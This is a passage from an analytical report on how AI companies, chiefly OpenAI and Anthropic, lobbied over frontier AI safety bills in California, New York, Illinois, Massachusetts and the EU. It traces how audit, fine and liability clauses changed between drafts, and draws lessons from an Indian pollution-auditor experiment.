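It is also possible that OpenAI always wanted a fixed list of duties and limited exposure to lawsuits. According to MultiState, only the state attorney general can enforce each of the three laws, and private citizens cannot sue under any of them. This protects developers much less than SB 3444 would have, because a victim may still be able to sue under ordinary negligence law. OpenAI's later conduct should help show which explanation is right. If it asks for a liability shield again, in another state or in a federal bill, its endorsement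 of SB 315 added to its earlier position rather than replacing it.

### Money on both sides of an election

Political spending is better evidence of what the spender wants than a statement is, because it costs more. Bloomberg Government estimates the money in the wider contest over AI policy at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political fund that can spend unlimited money on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It supports candidates who favour lighter regulation of AI, and its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic has paid for an opposing campaign.

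Brockman's donations belong in a separate entry from OpenAI's endorsements, because an executive's donation is not the company's. But when a company supports state safety laws and its president funds candidates likely to oppose them, reporters and legislators have good reason to ask which reflects what the company will do in private.

A victory for either side's candidates doesn't show that voters endorsed that side's view of regulation, because voters choose candidates for many reasons and a fund's advertisements need not mention AI. A victory may still frighten other politicians, which is part of what the donors are paying for. Anthropic's spending, like its support for legislation, could be sincere or self-interested, and the campaign-finance reports would look the same either way.

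### Bullock's challenge and Amodei's answer

In early December 2026 Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the legal research institute LawAI, argued that Anthropic's leaders had long spoken sensibly about frontier safety legislation, but that the company now had to be judged by its actions. Dario Amodei's reply ran to more than 2,200 words and drew nearly 1.9 million views, according to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange. The full text appears in Chinese translation in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026).

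Amodei's main claim is that Anthropic has lobbied privately for the strongest bills that could pass. In 2024 he concluded that California's SB 1047 would almost certainly be vetoed unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, and that all the large companies loathed it. He did not count Anthropic, which then had about 500 staff, as large. He spent weeks on the bill, wrote several alternative structures for it and most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and tried to soften the other companies' opposition, but they still found the amended version too strict. He writes that one investor made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

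Amodei gives a similar account of SB 53, the weaker law that California passed a year later. The bill drew partly on a stronger draft that Anthropic had prepared, but the bill's author had to compromise to keep at least one other large company neutral. Anthropic then promoted stronger bills in five other states, and Amodei believes the company played a key part in passing the Illinois law. He also describes repeated fights against federal attempts to override state rules.

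If this is right, a reader who relied only on public statements would blame the wrong company for SB 53's weakness. Anthropic took the blame because it endorsed the bill by name, while the pressure to weaken it came from companies that said less in public. Companies can also lobby privately for stronger rules, and a reader who assumes every closed meeting is an attempt to weaken them will mistake that support for opposition.

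Amodei is, however, a witness in his own defence. Other people could confirm or contradict most of what he describes.

| Amodei's claim | Who or what could confirm it |
|---|---|
| He wrote alternative structures for SB 1047 | The bill's sponsors and their staff |
| He tried to soften other companies' opposition | Those companies |
| He telephoned the governor about SB 1047 | The governor's office |
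| Anthropic supplied a stronger draft for SB 53 | The draft itself, and the bill's author |
| Anthropic promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts | State lobbying records and the bills' sponsors |
| Anthropic funded opposition to Leading the Future | Campaign-finance reports |

The Massachusetts claim has some independent support, because The Information found that Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI there. Fortune's account of SB 3261 is also consistent with the general pattern, though SB 3261 was not the Illinois bill that passed.

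Amodei's broadest claim, that there is no difference between what Anthropic advocates in private and what it publishes, is his weakest. He concedes that the company's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, went too far in overriding state law, and that he had not read it because it was not a serious attempt to pass a bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's head of federal affairs described the draft as a translation of the company's published proposals and said it had been shared with a small number of congressional offices. The private text and the public position therefore differed on at least that one clause. Haste may well be the reason, but the congressional offices had the draft whether or not Amodei had read it.

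Other critics, including Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, objected to the lobbying itself. Massie replied with a six-step path to regulatory capture: (1) chief executives draft laws to regulate themselves, (2) they set up political funds, (3) the politicians they fund pass the laws, (4) regulators receive broad discretion, (5) the industry shapes how they use it, and (6) consumers suffer. He placed AI at about the third step. The first two steps resemble what Amodei describes, but they would also describe a company that helped write a good law and then defended the legislators who voted for it. The case for capture therefore depends on the last three steps, which by Massie's count have not happened yet.

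Amodei's reply makes promises that critics can later hold Anthropic to. He promises support for internal risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, embedded evaluators with employee-like access, waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI, and a power to hold back models on safety grounds. He also says federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. Anthropic will back bills or propose amendments depending on how well the bills fit these ideas. That last commitment leaves the company a lot of discretion, because an amendment can strengthen a bill or gut it, and critics will have to read the wording of each one to tell which it does.

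## Compare the first draft with the text that passed

Lobbying records show what a company asked for, but to see what it got, a reader has to read the versions of the bill in order and find when each clause changed.

### How to trace a clause

The comparison starts with a dated list of versions. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) provides one for California's SB 1047, which legislators amended at least nine times between March and August 2024. For each line of the baseline checklist, the reader copies the wording from the earliest version, finds the version where it changes, and records the date. Committee analyses save a lot of time because legislative staff list the amendments and often explain them.

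Plain-text copies of Californian bills can mislead because they lose the formatting that marks amendments. Official prints strike through deleted words and put new ones in italics. In one plain-text copy of the April 2024 print, a developer "shall may determine" whether its model is exempt, because legislators had replaced "shall" with "may". Someone searching that copy for duties could quote one that had been removed.

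Working out who caused a change takes other evidence. The best is a dated letter requesting the change, followed by an amendment in similar words. The case is weaker if other people wanted the same change, and weaker still if the only evidence is that the company met the bill's author shortly beforehand. Sometimes nobody outside the negotiations can tell who caused the change, and the entry should then stay blank, even if one company had an obvious motive.

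### SB 1047 and Anthropic's letter

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers of very large models to write a safety and security protocol (the bill's term for a safety framework) and keep the ability to shut those models down. A senior officer would have had to certify compliance each year, under penalty of perjury, to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division.

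In July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill but would if legislators made all of the roughly fifteen changes it proposed. Wiener announced a large set of amendments in mid-August, and both chambers passed the bill at the end of the month.

| Clause | April 2024 | Anthropic's request, July | Text passed in August |
|---|---|---|---|
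| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Abolish it | Abolished, with some powers going to an existing agency and a nine-member board |
| Fines on developers | For any violation | Before harm, only for a missing or unimplemented protocol, false statements or imminent catastrophic risk | Only for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | Judge "reasonable care" partly by the protocol's quality | "Reasonable care", judged partly by the protocol's quality |
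| Access to the protocol | Copy to the Division | Publish a redacted version | Redacted version public, full text open to the attorney general |
| Perjury | Applies to certifications | Remove | Removed |
| Uniform prices for AI and computing | Required | Remove | Removed |
| Checks on large cloud customers | Required | Remove | Kept |
| Outside audit | "As appropriate" | No request | Annual from January 2026 |

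On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the company's version. Anthropic thought the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks, but wasn't certain.

Anthropic's influence is clearest in the reasonable-care clause. The company asked legislators to make the quality of a developer's protocol a factor in deciding whether the developer had exercised reasonable care, and just over three weeks later the amendments did so in much the same words.

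Other changes have more than one possible source. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the advocacy groups that sponsored the bill, attributes the end of uniform pricing to feedback from both start-ups and larger companies. In June, five weeks before Anthropic's letter, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) recorded Wiener's promise to keep working on the enforcement clauses and the whistleblower protections. Crediting Anthropic with all of the August amendments would therefore exaggerate its power. Several of its requests failed outright, including a longer deadline for reporting incidents, which appeared in SB 53 a year later.

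Anthropic's main complaint was that the state would enforce standards that nobody yet knew how to write. The company's own safety framework, the first in the industry, had taken senior staff months to draft, and applying it to one product launch still exposed many ambiguities. The lack of workable standards was a real fault in the bill, but adopting "reasonable care" dealt with much of it, because that standard is already familiar in negligence law. Legislators also stopped requiring developers to specify their tests before training began, after Anthropic pointed out that a training run can last several months.

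The company's objection to prescriptive rules was also temporary. It told Newsom that such rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once the industry had established good practices. In June 2026, roughly on that schedule, it proposed compulsory testing and a government power to block models. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would have had little reason to keep to that schedule.

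The change to fines went further than correcting the fault in the April text. That text would have let the attorney general seek up to 10% of a model's development cost for a first violation, even if no one had been hurt. Anthropic would have kept some enforcement before harm, against developers that failed to publish or implement a protocol. Legislators narrowed the fines further, so a developer that ignored its own protocol would have faced a fine only if harm or an imminent threat followed. The attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction, a power that Anthropic thought too broad.

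The fines were small even after harm had occurred. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, the maximum fine for a first violation was $10 million, which is 2% of the $500 million in damage at which a cyberattack on critical infrastructure counted as a critical harm under the bill. A court could also award damages, but only after damage had occurred.

Legislators strengthened other parts of the bill. Under the April version, a developer could exempt its own model by concluding that it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities. The Assembly committee removed that exemption in June.

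Whether the audit clause was weakened or strengthened depends on which earlier draft you compare it with. The April draft required developers to conduct audits but to use outsiders only "as appropriate". The June committee version was far stronger. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before releasing a model, which comes close to a licence. The bill that the California Legislature passed required an independent audit every year from 2026. It also had the state write binding rules for auditors and fine those who knowingly misrepresented their findings. Unlike the June version, it did not let a bad audit block a release by itself.

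The final clause was a large improvement on the April version. It started two years sooner than the June version but had lost that version's most powerful feature, the certificate. Calvin's list of the August amendments does not include this loss, so it probably happened earlier in the summer. Anthropic's letter did not request it.

### OpenAI's letter and the veto

On the day Anthropic wrote to the governor, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that federal agencies should handle the national security questions raised by frontier models, and that state regulation would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Kwon asked for no amendments. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

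The reply is slightly unfair, because Kwon did object to a state board and a state attorney general handling chemical, biological and nuclear threats. But no redrafting could have met that objection. Kwon also thanked Wiener's staff for several months of engagement, and OpenAI may have asked for particular changes in those conversations, but the letter itself contains no such requests to compare with the August text.

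Federal agencies know more about weapons than a Californian board would, but Congress had passed no comparable law. Kwon could cite only voluntary commitments, an executive order and bills that OpenAI supported, such as one backing the new US AI Safety Institute. A company that insists on federal rules when there are none is, in practice, asking for no binding rules for now.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. It is hard to credit OpenAI with the veto, because Newsom (2024) rejected its main argument, writing that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act. He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, so it could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous while imposing strict standards on large models doing basic work. He did not mention the audits.

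A governor's stated reasons for a veto are not always the real ones, so we can't tell from the message whether Amodei is right that the large companies' opposition doomed the bill. Members of California's congressional delegation had also urged a veto.

### SB 53 and the missing audit

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics and other experts, and Wiener based SB 53 on its recommendations in 2025. The new bill dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, its shutdown requirement and its liability rules. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes Wiener as saying the new bill has "no liability."

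SB 53 kept the published protocol, the incident reports, the whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. It mostly required companies to explain what they were doing, including to what extent they used outside assessors, so a company that used none could apparently comply by saying so.

The law Newsom signed does not fit his reason for vetoing SB 1047. He had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but the new law puts its heaviest duties on companies with both very large models and very large revenues.

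In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) amended the bill to require an annual independent audit of whether each large developer followed its own protocol. The audits would begin only in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The committee also exempted companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that the committee approved the bill 9–0 over the technology industry's objections.

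The audit clause lasted less than two months. A September analysis for the California Legislature lists its removal alongside an increase in the revenue threshold to $500 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, after both changes.

The evidence connects Anthropic to only one of the changes, the revenue threshold, even though that timing makes the company an obvious suspect. Amodei later said that Anthropic had not supported SB 53 until the bill exempted all but the biggest labs, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. On audits, Anthropic had told Newsom in 2024 that third-party auditors were one way to keep regulation adaptable, although it worried about how the state would instruct them.

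In the account that 凤凰网科技 carries in full, Amodei doesn't name the large company that Wiener had to keep neutral or the clauses it wanted changed. A better source is the California Chamber of Commerce and its allied trade groups, which in July opposed the bill "unless amended" and presumably said which amendments they wanted. OpenAI had also complained about the bill, and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes the company's warnings about stifled innovation as even weaker once the audits were removed. This evidence doesn't prove who got the clause removed.

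Whoever was responsible, deleting the audit requirement weakened enforcement. The attorney general can still sue a developer for breaking its own plan, but first has to learn of the breach from a whistleblower, an incident report or the developer itself. The obvious objection to the audits was a shortage of qualified auditors, and the committee had already addressed it by delaying the requirement until 2030.

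Newspaper lists of what a bill lost need the same checking. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the final law weakened every provision to some degree and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold, so the cut was a serious loss. But the article also counts the permission to redact trade secrets as a loss, though it was already in the July text. And the final law broadened the definition of catastrophic risk, from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in the July text to more than 50.

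### New York's RAISE Act

The March 2025 draft of New York's RAISE Act included a duty to hire third-party auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The enacted law has no such duty, as Davis Wright Tremaine confirms. Accounts disagree about the version in between, which the legislature passed in June 2025.

eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* includes audits in its list of what that version required. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York initially passed an audit requirement, and that negotiators quietly stripped it out over the following months under heavy industry influence. On the other side, the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, a plain-language overview of the bill that went to the governor, describes safety protocols, safeguards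 and access for state officials, with no audit.

The bill numbers help separate the versions, because a New York governor cannot rewrite a bill before signing it. Kathy Hochul signed S 6953-B, the version covered by the guide, in December 2025. The changes she had agreed with legislators followed in a separate bill, S 8828, in January 2026. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) describes the act she signed as setting transparency, safety and incident-reporting requirements. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* had likewise called the June version primarily a transparency bill.

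Legislators therefore probably removed the audit duty before the June vote, and eWeek may have relied on a summary of an earlier draft. If the duty was removed that early, lobbying of the legislature in the spring of 2025 is a better place to look for who had the clause removed than the later bargaining with Hochul. NYU Stern names no company and quotes no request, so responsibility for the change remains unknown.

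The later bargaining did weaken other parts of the act.

| Clause | Earlier text | Law as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Required as introduced, probably gone by June 2025 | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Included as introduced | None |
| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm (June 2025) | No ban among the core duties |
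| Maximum fine | $30 million (June 2025) | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| Coverage | Models above a training cost or computing threshold (June 2025) | Heaviest duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue |
| Harm threshold | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage (June 2025) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office |

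Losing the release ban probably matters more than losing the audit. An audit can reveal that a company is breaking its own rules, but the ban would have given the state grounds to act against a dangerous release even if the company had followed its rules.

The best argument for these changes is uniformity, since the amended act closely follows California's law. OpenAI complained in 2024 about a patchwork of state laws, and a developer does benefit from a single set of definitions. But uniformity doesn't require low fines. New York's new maximum for a first violation matches the figure California reached only after cutting its proposed fine by 90%. Once states start copying a template, a company that wins a concession in the first state may not have to ask for it again. Illinois showed in 2026 that a state could copy the template and still add an audit.

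New York also gained a dedicated office that California lacks. The bill's sponsor says in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* that the office, part of the Department of Financial Services and funded by fees on developers, can enforce the law and issue rules. It could therefore tighten some duties without waiting for the legislature. The announcement also mentions the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk. This is a subject that a developer's published plan has to describe, not a surviving audit duty.

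### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for general-purpose models and leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. Independent experts chosen by the European Commission published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025.

The final Code requires companies with the most capable models to have independent outsiders evaluate them, in addition to the companies' own tests. A company is exempt if its model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been fully assessed. It is also exempt if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

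Both exceptions address practical problems. Evaluators are scarce, and testing every minor update would waste their time. A duty that no company could meet would stop releases. But the company makes the first judgement about whether each exception applies, and if it defines "qualified" narrowly enough, few evaluators will meet the definition. The exceptions remain corrections only as long as the Commission's AI Office checks how companies use them.

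*Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), by the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued that industry had weakened the Code. It found that model developers got dedicated workshops with the experts in charge of the drafting, while most of the nearly one thousand other participants had much less direct access. Consulting developers separately made some sense, since they would have to carry out the duties and knew how their models were built. The unequal access shows that developers had a better opportunity to influence the text, but blaming a particular company for either exception would take a dated request that matches the wording, like the one in Anthropic's letter in California.

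Signing began that summer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code. Meta refused, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach.

xAI's partial signature still commits it to using outside evaluators, because that duty is in the chapter it signed. Meta's refusal to sign matters more for oversight. The company must still obey the Act and find other ways to show that it does, but it has made no promise under the Code to let outsiders evaluate its models.

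## Check who examines the company, who picks them and what they see

Even when an outside check isn't weakened during drafting, it can reveal very little. The examiner may see only the documents the company selects, or may keep quiet for fear of losing next year's contract. The next step is to find out what the examiner's job is, who chooses and pays them, how much they see, and who decides what the public reads.

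### Following the plan and being safe

Because a compliance audit and an evaluation of a model answer different questions, a company can pass one and fail the other.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company promises in its framework to ask each new model 200 questions about biological weapons and to hold back any model that answers more than 80% correctly. The auditor accurately reports that staff ran the test, that the model scored 60% and that the right manager signed the form. An evaluator then works with the same model for a month and reports, also accurately, that it gives a trained biologist serious help with steps the questions didn't cover.

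Compliance audits are still worth having. They can catch a company that quietly drops its tests when a release is running late. The evidence is mostly records, so two honest auditors should read it in much the same way.

But the company writes the plan, and some published frameworks contain commitments that no auditor could find a company had breached. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes one that says "we may also solicit external expert input".

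### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It requires each frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with one section of the act. Under that section, the company must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. The act barely specifies how strict the framework must be.

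The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This gives an ambitious auditor a reason to look beyond the paperwork, since it is hard to tell whether a claim about a model's risk is misleading without seeing the test results behind it. But the act excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. It also grants the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" without mentioning the models themselves, so a cautious auditor could complete the audit without examining a model.

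The company picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. However, the act does not stop a company from replacing an auditor after a critical report. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation, such as skipping the audit or breaking its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later one.

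Much of this came out of negotiation. The sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) on 11 May, then filed a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) on 19 May to replace it. The audit clauses of the second text became law unchanged.

| Clause | 11 May | 19 May, and the final act |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the audit duty | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
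| Start of the framework duty | No separate date | 1 January 2028 |
| Auditor's competence | No rule | Demonstrated competence, including access to experts in frontier model safety |
| Conflicts of interest | No rule | No financial interest either way, no fee tied to the result, conflicts listed in the report |
| What the auditor reports | Any non-compliance found | Whether the company "substantially complied", and any material deviations |
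| Access | Unredacted materials, as necessary | All materials reasonably necessary, under the company's security protocols |
| Copy the state can request | Redacted only where federal law requires | Redacted for trade secrets and security as well |
| Deadline for publication | None | 30 days after the company receives the report |
| Compliance through federal rules | For incident reporting only | For the whole act, if the federal rules require equivalent audits |

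Some of these changes strengthened outside oversight and others weakened it. The 11 May text would have let a company hire an auditor it partly owned, and the second amendment ruled this out. The security protocols are harder to judge. A company has good reason to stop visitors from taking away details of an unreleased model, but the act also lets it restrict note-taking, and an auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to write a detailed report.

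The change to the state's copy of the report is probably the most damaging. The attorney general could have requested a nearly complete report under the earlier text, but the act lets the company first remove trade secrets and other sensitive material, even though the attorney general is the only official who can sue over a bad audit. If companies feared that rivals would get the report through a public-records request, that was a legitimate concern, but the same amendment addressed it by exempting unredacted audit reports from the state's freedom-of-information law. It didn't also need to let companies withhold material from the attorney general.

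It is hard to say who was responsible. Capitol News Illinois reports that the later amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state emergency agency and Secure AI, a non-profit that supported the audit, but it does not match each concern to a clause. Secure AI, for example, had at least as much reason as any company to want competent auditors.

The timing of the endorsements is slight evidence of acceptance. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced its support on 13 May, and that by the next day an Anthropic lobbyist had told a Senate committee that the company also supported the bill. Both companies therefore backed the text while it still started audits in 2027 and gave the state a nearly complete copy. They may have known that changes were coming, since both had lobbyists in the talks, but neither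 made the later start a public condition of its support.

Edly-Allen had earlier sponsored a stricter bill that added child-protection duties. She told Moore that she switched to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" from the negotiations, but Moore does not report whose they were. Anthropic supported the House version of the stricter bill.

OpenAI later called SB 315 "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". On the day the House passed it unanimously, the company published a governance framework designed to fit the Illinois, California and New York rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). OpenAI thus had a plan ready for an auditor to check long before the law required one, and had also chosen what the auditor would check it against.

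The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, according to NYU Stern. They argued that there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. Representative Daniel Didech, who handled the bill in the House, told Capitol News Illinois that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. That is a good answer on staffing but a weaker one on standards. The act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but hardly exist for frontier AI, so auditors in 2028 may have to choose their own standards.

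### When the Illinois duties start

Law firms disagree on when the act takes effect. Cooley gives 1 January 2028, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, gives 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit requirements starting a year later.

Levi and colleagues are right. The act has no general starting date, and Illinois bills that pass before June without one take effect the following January. From 1 January 2027, a large developer must also have a current disclosure statement on file, listing its owners and contact details, to operate a frontier model in the state. The act doesn't postpone incident reports or whistleblower protection beyond that date.

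A company that first crosses the size threshold after the audit duty begins gets 90 days to comply. The act sets a date by which a company must start hiring auditors but no deadline for the auditor to finish, and the 30-day period for publication starts only when the report is delivered. The public may therefore see no audit until late 2028 or 2029.

### The Massachusetts evaluation

On 24 July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development package with AI rules attached, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The package includes an annual compliance audit like the one in Illinois, but goes further by adding a separate evaluation of the models themselves at least every 120 days.

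The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) sets out how the two reviews would work. It is a floor amendment from the day before the vote, so the wording that passed may differ in places. The company would publish its own assessment of catastrophic risk at least every 180 days. Evaluators would then assess each type of risk themselves, say where they disagreed with the company, and judge whether it had blacked out anything important. They would also assess how far the models could automate AI research.

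| | Illinois audit | Massachusetts evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Compliance with the act and the company's framework | Danger from the models |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every 120 days |
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary | The same, plus the most capable models and answers to relevant questions |
| Who picks the examiner | The company | The company |
| Who pays | The company | The company, at market rates, unless the state arranges other funding |
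| Who publishes the report | The company | The evaluator |

The right to publish probably matters as much as the extra access, because it lets evaluators report bad news prominently under their own name instead of leaving it to a company summary that could make it hard to find. The amendment would also make evaluators declare to the attorney general, before they start, who funds them and what other work they do for the company.

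OpenAI opposes the Massachusetts reviews. Donnie Fowler, who runs its state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers, and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). OpenAI says the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks that worry legislators. It wants other states to copy Illinois, and Fowler said inconsistent rules just mean "confusion".

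The argument that reviews would delay releases is weaker than it sounds. Under the floor amendment, a company would not have to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and Ryan reports that the state could not use the findings to halt development. The reviews could still slow a release by taking up the time of the staff who prepare it. If each review took a month, three a year would keep evaluators in the building for a quarter of the year. That burden has to be weighed against the risk that an annual check would miss several new models.

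Uniformity is a better argument, as it was in New York, but it would be more persuasive if OpenAI proposed a national evaluation on the Massachusetts model. If other states followed Illinois as asked, the compliance audit would become the standard everywhere, and nobody outside the company would have to test anything.

Anthropic calls the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", and has urged states to pass stricter rules while there is no federal standard. Both statements support strong state law in general, but neither explains why 120 days is the right interval. The best case for frequent reviews is that developers release and update models throughout the year, so a report on last winter's model is of little use in judging the one on sale in autumn. Safety groups also support the proposal, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts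 AI Safety Bill*.

The amendment would start the evaluations on 1 January 2027 but give the attorney general a year after the act took effect to publish standards for evaluators, so the first few rounds could take place before anyone had defined a qualified evaluator. This may be the draft's most practical fault, yet none of the companies seems to have stressed it. Starting the evaluations later would be a sound correction, provided the standards had a firm deadline.

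In early December 2026 the provision was still not law. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the House voted 148–2 for its own version of the package, which has no frontier AI rules, and that six legislators have been negotiating a compromise since 30 July. One of them, Senator Barry Finegold, sponsored the AI provisions. Governor Maura Healey, who left such rules out of the original proposal, would also have to agree.

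Bills that do not reach Healey before the session ends on 5 January 2027 will expire. In November the House majority leader, Michael Moran, doubted that the legislature would finish all 13 bills then in negotiation (Lisinski, 2026, *Lower your expectations*). The companies that oppose the evaluations may therefore get what they want without a vote.

### What changed when plants stopped choosing their auditors

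In both states the company would choose its examiner and would normally pay. Unusually good evidence on the effects of this arrangement comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since the 1990s, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured each plant's air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator. The regulator could order a plant to close or cut off its water and electricity, so an honest report could be very expensive for the plant. An auditor known for honest reports could expect to lose clients.

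The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half to enter a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements, and the auditors knew this would happen.
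- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, auditors chosen by the plants reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust in the air). When the engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, where an auditor would put an invented number to make it look plausible.

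Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully on plants in the new one, so the difference was not due to the new system having more honest auditors.

The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the plants' readings were spread). The largest cuts came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

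Random assignment makes it very unlikely that the plants in the new system happened to be cleaner. But the researchers tested the four changes as a package, so the results don't show how much each contributed. A legislator who copied only the central payment might get a much smaller improvement.

### What does not carry over to AI

The package relied on a second measurement: an engineer could put a probe in the same chimney and check the auditor's number against a legal limit. AI evaluators have no equally reliable check. If one concludes that a model gives dangerous help with a cyberattack and a second disagrees, the second may have tried less hard. Paying evaluators for agreement could also lead them to copy one another.

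Compliance audits are closer to the Gujarat case. Whether a company ran a promised test before a release is a factual question that a second auditor could check in the company's records. Repeat checks would therefore suit the Illinois audit, but the act does not provide for any.

Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and a good supply of auditors, but there are only a few frontier AI developers and perhaps not many more organisations able to evaluate their models properly. Random assignment would sometimes send an evaluator to a company whose systems it did not understand, or to one where its staff used to work. A regulator could still choose at random from a short list of qualified organisations without conflicts of interest.

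The Gujarat regulator could shut a plant down. An accurate report about an AI developer might lead to a $1 million fine in Illinois, and Massachusetts could not use an evaluation to stop anything. Better incentives for auditors may therefore make reports more truthful without changing much of what companies do.

Central payment should be easier to copy. A fund paid for by a few very rich companies would be simple to run, and Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering its act. The Massachusetts amendment comes closer to the Gujarat package, because it would have the attorney general seek public or pooled money for evaluators. But that money depends partly on the legislature voting the funds, and the company would still choose which evaluator to hire.

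Vetting examiners would not solve the problem of companies choosing their own. The FRONTIER Act would license examiners, and Anthropic's draft federal bill would let them register themselves, but Gujarat's pollution auditors already had official approval when they were making up readings.

### How outside testing works now

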